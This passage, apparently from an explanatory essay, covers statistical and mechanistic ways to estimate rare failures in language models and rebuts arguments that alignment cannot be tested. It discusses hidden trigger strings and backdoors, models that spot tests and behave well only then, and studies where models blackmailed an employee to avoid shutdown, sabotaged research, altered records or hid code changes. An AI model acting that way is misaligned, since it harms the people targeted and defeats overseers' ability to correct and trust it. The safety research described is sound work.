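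A higher confidence level requires a larger constant. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million when an evaluation of one million samples finds none, which matches a two-sided 99% interval. The large evaluation also showed differences between models that a normal test would rank as equal. On one template for school mathematics problems, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

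Safety tests are usually much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of harmful requests, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time would have a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts.

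A bound also covers only what the trials varied. Giving a model 313 requests once each tests something different from giving it one request 313 times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the StrongREJECT requests. Under greedy decoding, the model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

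Another language model judged the answers. With so many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. But the judge used for both models flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for OLMo-3 7B. False alarms therefore cannot explain most of the 74% for Llama unless they were much more common on Llama's answers.

### Making rare failures common

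Importance sampling draws outputs from a model altered to produce the behaviour being measured more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose we want to estimate how often the toy model continues *snow* with *rain sun*. The true probability is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. We alter the model so that it picks *rain* with probability 0.8 and then *sun* with probability 0.5, which makes *rain sun* appear in 40% of runs. To correct for this, we count each appearance as 0.015 / 0.4 = 0.0375 of an occurrence. The average per run is then 0.4 × 0.0375 = 0.015, which matches the true probability, and *rain sun* appears about 27 times as often as it would in the original model.

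Nobody knows a full-sized model's total probability of failure in advance. But the correction requires only the probability of each sampled output under each of the two models, which a tester with access to both can calculate.

Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to models' activations. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

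They then had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording, so an accurate estimate for one wording can be far off for another. They checked their estimates by plain sampling with 10,000 answers per request, which is enough to check the 19% but too few to confirm the one-in-a-million figure.

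In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the weights instead. They train the altered model to raise a score related to the failure, so they need no examples of the failure itself. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the score might reward delete commands.

They tested this on more than 300 events in GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-weight Gemma 2 model. For one type of event, with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still rough. In GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events with probabilities below 10^−7 averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. With an error that large, a failure that occurs ten times in a billion uses could be estimated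 to occur anywhere from less than once to about 160 times.

All importance sampling has a weakness that is hard to detect. If a model can fail in several ways and the altered version rarely fails in one of them, most sets of samples will include no failures of that kind. The estimate will then usually be too low, even though the samples look consistent.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a test

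A prompt can have a measurable chance of causing a failure even when it has not yet caused one. Jones and colleagues measure this chance for every prompt in a small test and use the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large n

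−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.5%. The values of −ln Q are 6.91 and 5.30, a ratio of 0.767. Multiplying by 0.767 again gives 4.06 for one prompt in 10,000, or a failure probability of 1.7%. Another step gives 4.4% for one in 100,000.

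To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of the 19 dangerous substances. They fitted the formula to the ten highest values in a set of 100 to 1,000 prompts and used it to forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

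Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts in the test. The forecasts were much more accurate for the multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

Many small risks can also add up to a large one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to cause a failure.

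Their largest forecasts covered sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, and a forecast for billions of prompts would extend the fitted line much further. A fit to ten points also depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test set.

### Estimates from a model's internals

Sampling and search both rely on a model's outputs. Another approach uses the model's activations or weights to estimate how often it would fail, even if no one has seen it fail.

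*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes an early test of this idea. Wu and Hilton fed random inputs to transformers with one, two and four layers and asked how often a particular token had the highest logit. They found the true rates by running 4.3 billion inputs, and chose tokens with rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

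Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the token and used importance sampling. A third method split the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones without running the model again. The two search methods gave better estimates, but they depend on finding an input that produces the token.

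Sometimes the probability of an output is easy to estimate even though no practical search could find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but the function behaves as if its outputs were random, so each has a probability of about 2^−256.

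Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same small models again. The searches often found nothing for the rarest tokens, so their estimates were zero. The method of recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent.

Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of 10^−8, for example, could be the last of eight stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than the older method's but more scattered. A tester who fears underestimates most might still prefer the older method, because its errors are mostly overestimates.

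Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running it on samples. They start with the averages and correlations of the inputs and use the weights to calculate how these change at each layer. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling. The method did best on rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its error was sometimes below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than sampling could detect with similar computation.

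However, these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training gives weights a structure that the calculation would have to take into account. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows why knowing this structure can help. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of around one in a million, seeing it happen would take about 10^18 samples, while testing the conditions separately would take about three million. This reduction depends on the conditions being independent. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the approach still needs tools for identifying structure in trained weights, among other things.

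Compact proofs use an understanding of a model's structure to guarantee a minimum accuracy. Suppose a model reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and must return the largest. Running it on all 64^4 inputs, about 17 million, would prove exactly how accurate it is. A researcher who has worked out how the model finds the largest number can instead check the parts of the calculation that matter and prove that the rest cannot change the answer too often. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of the model and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a shorter proof and a tighter bound.

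*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, applied the method to one-layer models trained on a task of this kind. The method is hard to extend to larger models mainly because the explanation leaves out a small part of each calculation. A proof has to assume the worst case for every resulting error, and these worst cases compound, even though in practice many of the errors would cancel. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating the errors' typical effect instead.

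### Failures tied to particular prompts

A rate measured on random prompts applies only to the kind of prompts tested. If a failure affects only one type of prompt, and that type makes up a millionth of the test prompts but a thousandth of those in real use, the failure rate in use will be 1,000 times the measured rate. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and they point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

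The extreme case is a model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular string of k tokens. If a tester draws tokens uniformly at random, the chance of getting that string at a given position is V^−k. For three tokens from Llama 3.1's vocabulary, this is about one in 2 × 10^15. A million random prompts of 1,000 tokens contain about a billion positions where the string could appear, so the chance of finding it is about one in two million. For a five-token string, the chance of finding it in the same prompts is less than one in 10^16.

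Few testers use uniformly random tokens, and some strings are far more common in ordinary text than in random tokens, so testing on real conversations would quickly turn up a trigger like "Happy New Year" but not a random password. A search guided by the model's gradients might find some triggers that sampling would miss, but the SHA-256 example shows that a model's code can make a trigger impractical to find even for someone who has all the weights.

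Wu and Hilton suggest estimating failure rates over a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might receive in use. But if a three-token string triggers a failure, even a perfect estimate over uniformly random prompts could be as low as one in a trillion, while an attacker who knows the string can trigger the failure every time.

### Forecasting the average: training loss

Some averages are predictable before a model exists. Training loss is the average surprise per token on training text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

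L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the surprise that would remain with unlimited weights and data. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the other two terms add 0.08 and 0.16, for a predicted loss of about 1.94 nats. Doubling both N and D lowers the prediction to 1.89.

The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 to data reconstructed from the original paper and got a first term of 1.82 instead of 1.69. For the 70-billion-weight example, however, their version predicts a loss of 1.97, only 0.04 higher than the original formula does. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes using a similar formula, known as a scaling law, to accurately forecast the model's final loss from smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth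 of the computation.

An accurate forecast of the loss gives almost no information about rare failures. If a model's prediction were badly wrong for one token in a billion, adding 20 nats to the loss on that token, the average loss would rise by only 0.00000002 nats.

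## Does the size of these numbers make models unpredictable?

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion essay for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that no amount of testing can show that a language model is aligned, meaning that it behaves in accordance with human values. He writes that users can give a model an "uncountably large" number of prompts, so the number of functions it could learn is effectively infinite, and testers can try only a tiny part of that range.

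He then compares the function of telling humans the truth with that of telling them the truth until the model gains power over them at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lying afterward. Both give the same answers until that moment, so every test result before then fits both. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one.

In his longer paper, published in the journal *AI & Society*, Arvan argues that for every aligned function that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned ones fit it too. He concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

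### How many prompts there are

In mathematics, a set is countable if we can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any, even if the list never ends. Otherwise, it is uncountable. Prompts are countable even with no limit on their length, because we can list all those of one token, then all those of two tokens, and so on. The real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, because any such list leaves some of them out.

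Deployed models limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. The number of functions a model can learn is also finite, because it cannot exceed the number of possible weight configurations. Arvan puts ChatGPT at about 1.75 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, the number of configurations has about 8.4 trillion digits.

These corrections barely weaken his argument. A trillion tests a second since the Big Bang would total about 4 × 10^29 tests, while Llama 3.1's context window can hold any of 10^669,526 different sequences. But the number of untested prompts does not explain why testing is inadequate, because the accuracy of a random sample does not depend on that number.

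Arvan also writes that a model can face an uncountable number of *situations*. The world may well vary continuously, but a language model receives only tokens, so two situations that produce the same tokens are the same input. This can make matters worse, because a command to delete files is harmless in a test environment and disastrous on a hospital's server, and the model can't tell them apart if the text is the same in both.

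### Many bad functions, but how probable?

The toy model, with its 27 possible functions under greedy decoding, shows where the claim about probability comes from. Suppose only one token is acceptable after each of its three prompts, and the model has passed tests on two of them. Three functions fit these results, and two of them are bad. More generally, if a fraction g of the possible answers to each prompt is acceptable and u prompts remain untested, the share of fitting functions that behave well everywhere is

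g^u

With g = 0.5 and u = 100, that is less than one in 10^30.

This share is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce every function that fits. If it were, learning would be impossible, because the answers to different prompts would be independent. A model that had solved a million addition problems would do no better than chance on the next one. Real models do solve new problems, and they write sensible text in contexts that almost never appeared in their training data.

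Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows what tests can and cannot do here. For two functions that both pass every test,

P(bad | tests) / P(good | tests) = P(bad) / P(good)

Tests eliminate the functions that fail, but they leave the odds between the remaining ones unchanged. Those odds depend on how training works.

Infinitely many bad functions can together have a tiny probability. Suppose a model has a 1/2 chance of being truthful forever, a 1/4 chance of first lying on day 1, a 1/8 chance of first lying on day 2, and so on. After ten truthful days, infinitely many bad functions still fit the evidence, but the chance that the model is truthful forever has risen to 99.9%. If the model instead has a 1/2 chance of being truthful forever and a 1/2 chance of first lying on a specific date a year away, the chance that it is truthful forever is still 50% after ten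 truthful days.

Training does not select evenly among functions. Even in the two-neuron network, 29 of the 81 weight configurations gave the same function, while some functions came from only one. For full-sized models, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. But uneven selection could favor bad functions as well as good ones, so it does not refute Arvan's conclusion about probability, which remains unproven.

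### Emeralds, bridges and people

Philosophers use the term underdetermination for evidence that fits more than one theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two well-known examples. René Descartes noted that his experiences would be the same if a demon were deceiving him about the whole world. Nelson Goodman's example, from 1955, concerns prediction. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but someone who expects all emeralds to be green will make different predictions about those first examined after that date than someone who expects them all to be grue.

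A question on the forum LessWrong, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, applies the same reasoning to gravity. Everything observed about gravity so far also fits theories that it will stop working next year or the year after. Likewise, a bridge that has stood for fifty years might collapse next week, and a colleague who has always been honest might steal as soon as she gets the key to the safe. If finite evidence could never support a prediction, nobody could rely on bridges or colleagues either.

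The questioner replies that we can prefer the simplest explanation in nature but not in language models, because learning algorithms can have complex unintended consequences. This is partly right. Engineers trust a bridge partly because it has stood so far, but also because they know how steel behaves and have watched thousands of other bridges. We have no comparable theory of language models, and each new version is a new weight configuration with a short record. We therefore have reason to be less confident in models than in bridges, but evidence about models still has some value.

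Arvan accepts the comparison with people. He writes that societies get acceptable behavior through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct, deter bad conduct and correct those who misbehave, and that AI will need the same treatment. But deterrence works only if we can predict how people or models will respond to it, and the evidence for that prediction is also finite. If his argument ruled out all such predictions, it would also rule out his remedy. A more modest version of his argument is sensible. Since evidence about a model's motives is incomplete, developers should also limit what the model can do.

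Evidence that a system works can also come from analyzing its design. A reply on LessWrong gives the example of Intel's 1994 recall of Pentium chips that made errors in division, which cost the company $475 million. There are 2^128 possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, and testing them all at a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years. Intel turned to formal verification, which proves from a circuit's design that it gives the right answers. According to the reply, Intel then went 30 years without another major recall over a design error.

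Nobody can yet do this for the behavior of a large language model. Accordance with human values, unlike a correct quotient, has no exact definition. Researchers have so far produced compact proofs only for very small models.

### Conditions that tests cannot reproduce

Arvan's argument is stronger when the conditions in use differ from those in the tests. No model has had power over humanity, so nobody has seen how one would behave with it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Developers cannot safely test a model on these inputs, so they have to rely on good behavior carrying over from safe ones.

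Testers can simulate some triggers. A model's weights do not change with the date, and it can learn the date only from its input, so testers in 2025 could have tested for the switch by writing "2026" in the prompt. Arvan's statement that no research could reveal the switch in advance is therefore too strong for a trigger that depends only on the date. Control of real infrastructure is harder to simulate, because small details may reveal the simulation.

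A model that recognizes tests causes a different problem. Suppose it recognizes 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only about ten of 1,000 trials without a failure give any information about its behavior in use. The calculation behind the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 26%, instead of the 0.3% for 1,000 informative trials. Even 26% is too low if those ten trials differ from real use in other ways.

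### Does good behavior carry over to new situations?

Researchers can study part of this question by training a model on one kind of situation and testing it on another. Much of this work uses scenarios from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study that gave models a goal and closed off every ethical way to achieve it. In one scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and many models resorted to blackmail.

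*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. The last column of the table shows the average result of three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
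| Similar scenarios, with answers that also explain the ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice in the last row came from ordinary conversations in which the user, not the model, had to make the difficult choice. Training on it worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios like the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer, compared it with its constitution (Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave), and then rewrote it. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

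Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit of other kinds of behavior. This is an example of the illusion of progress that Arvan warns safety testing can create. The model trained on advice did best in the audit, which is evidence against his stronger claim, because its good behavior carried over to situations quite unlike its training.

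Training on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs also helped. In one experiment, it lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, models fall back on patterns from their pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a different name. If they are right, a model's behavior in a new situation leans toward what pre-training made familiar, which may be bad, rather than being drawn evenly from all the functions that fit its safety training.

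All these results come from tests with fictional scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on the three original tests, but Kutasov and colleagues write that their audits cannot rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic. In a later study, Anthropic looked for new failures in simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabeling a transcript.

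In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each problem already had a public benchmark, so the study does not show how to fix a failure that nobody has noticed.

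Unwanted behavior can carry over as well. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a model picks up from the "teacher" model that writes its training examples. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trained model's tendency to blackmail and its confusion about the date, but deleting those prompts did not. They still do not know which features of the remaining examples pass these traits on.

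Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carried over and some did not. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In 2025, Anthropic knew of no real cases of the kind of misalignment seen in its blackmail study.

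In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### An argument from mistake bounds

*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) gives a different argument for unpredictability, based on a guessing game. A learner has a list of possible rules, one of which is correct. Each rule labels every item 0 or 1. An opponent shows the items one at a time, and the learner guesses each label and then finds out whether the guess was right. Littlestone's dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on even the best learner.

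Suppose the items are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and each rule gives the label 1 to every number at or above some cutoff. There are four rules, with the cutoff at 1, 2, 3 or above 3. The opponent shows the number 2 and declares the guess wrong, whatever it is. Two rules remain, and they disagree about one number, so the opponent shows that number and declares the guess wrong again. Only one rule is left, so the dimension is 2.

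In Spelda and Stritecky's version, the rules are safe responses to a forbidden request, the items are tokens, and a mistake is a departure from the safest response. They rely on Manurangsi and Rubinstein's proof that no program can approximate Littlestone's dimension to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that certain logic problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe.

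Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people who can only prompt a model and do not have the safe responses cannot predict how many mistakes it will make. This applies to attackers as well as responsible users, which they call "safety symmetry". They argue that responsible users still benefit from testing and repairs, while attackers lose a predictable way to break the model.

Their examples show how much prediction depends on secrecy. They asked GPT-4o a question, gave it a paper containing the preferred answer, and correctly predicted that the response would begin with that answer. In another request, they included a hint that reversed the preferred answer, and GPT-4o followed the hint. These are single requests, so they illustrate the idea but don't measure how often it holds.

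The proof also has little bearing on how often a deployed model causes harm. It shows that *some* lists of rules are hard to analyze, not that a real model's safe responses form such a list. A rough limit on the number of mistakes is easy to find for any list, because a learner who always guesses with the majority of the remaining rules eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. With a million rules, that learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

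The number of mistakes also does not measure danger. A polite refusal in unexpected words could differ from the preferred response at nearly every token, while deleting a single "not" could make a safe answer harmful. Attackers do not need to calculate a mistake bound, since they can keep trying prompts until one works. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that the symmetry also no longer holds if attackers have tampered with the training data, because they then have a secret trigger that auditors lack.

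### Calculations with no shortcut

Astronomers can calculate Earth's position a thousand years from now without following it day by day. Some systems have no such shortcut, and the only way to find their thousandth state is to work through the 999 before it. Scientists call this computational irreducibility. If it applies to language models, the quickest way to find out exactly what a model will write is to run it.

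Developers can copy a model, give the copy the same prompt as the original and inspect the answer before anyone acts on it. This works less well for an agent that operates for days, because its later prompts depend on how people and other software respond to it, and developers would have to simulate those responses too.

There may also be a shortcut for predicting one property of an answer even when there is none for predicting the whole answer. The number 7^1000 has 846 digits, but we can find the last one without calculating the others. The last digits of successive powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and 1,000 is a multiple of four, so the last digit is 1. Similarly, a safety check only has to show that an answer will be harmless, without predicting every word.

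Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even this more limited prediction may be impossible for highly intelligent systems. They first consider a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no single program can decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe to run. The proof relies on the result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that similar reasoning rules out a universal test of whether a program works as a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

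Their own argument is about deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation before it has deliberated. If a simple program could predict whether the system's actions would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run that program on itself and get the result early. They conclude that no such program can exist.

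But we can predict that a model will act safely without predicting its exact decision. A chess program that considers only legal moves will never make an illegal one, and we know this without working out which move it will choose. Their argument also applies only to a simple predictor that must be completely certain. Developers could instead use a checker as large as the model and accept a very small chance of error.

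Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a better answer to the suggestion that knowing a system's goal is enough to predict its behavior. Nobody could predict every move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but people could predict that its moves would help it win. Their answer is that training does not guarantee the intended goal. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze may actually have learned to prefer red floors, and if it gets red paint, it may start painting the ground. To know which goal it has learned, we need evidence about how its behavior carries over to new situations, and we need the same evidence for language models.

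### Predictable pressure, unpredictable molecules

A liter of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Nobody could list all their possible arrangements, but the pressure is easy to calculate from the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules. When N independent contributions add up, the random variation in the total is roughly 1/√N of its size, which for a liter of air is less than one part in 100 billion.

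Averages over a model's outputs can be predictable for the same reason. If a model fails on 1% of requests and the failures are independent, a million requests will produce about 10,000 failures, give or take 100.

The comparison is less reassuring when one action can do great damage. An engineer designing a boiler can ignore individual molecules because none of them can burst it, but a single command from an AI agent can delete a company's records. Suppose each action by an agent earns $1, except for one in a million, which costs $1 billion. The true average is a loss of about $999 per action. Yet a trial of 100,000 actions has a 90% chance of including no such loss and therefore showing an average gain of $1 per action.

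Copies of a model are also less independent than molecules in a gas, because they have the same weights. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the number of failures averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. If a shared rare condition instead makes all 1,000 fail together 1% of the time, and none fail otherwise, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 100.

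### Finite and deterministic, but hard to predict

Being a finite program that follows fixed rules does not make a model predictable either. With fixed arithmetic and greedy decoding, a complete table of prompts and answers exists in principle. For Llama 3.1, it would need more than 10^669,000 rows, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Each run of the model produces one row, which may be a poor guide to the answers for similar prompts because a small change to the prompt can lead to different text.

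A model can be hard to predict even when we have all its weights, as the SHA-256 example showed. Its written reasoning can help, but may leave out much of what determines the answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributes many of the risks of AI to this opacity. He writes that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behavior, and have trouble ruling it out, because they do not understand their models' internal mechanisms. He adds that the opacity also makes it hard to find definitive evidence that these risks exist on a large scale.
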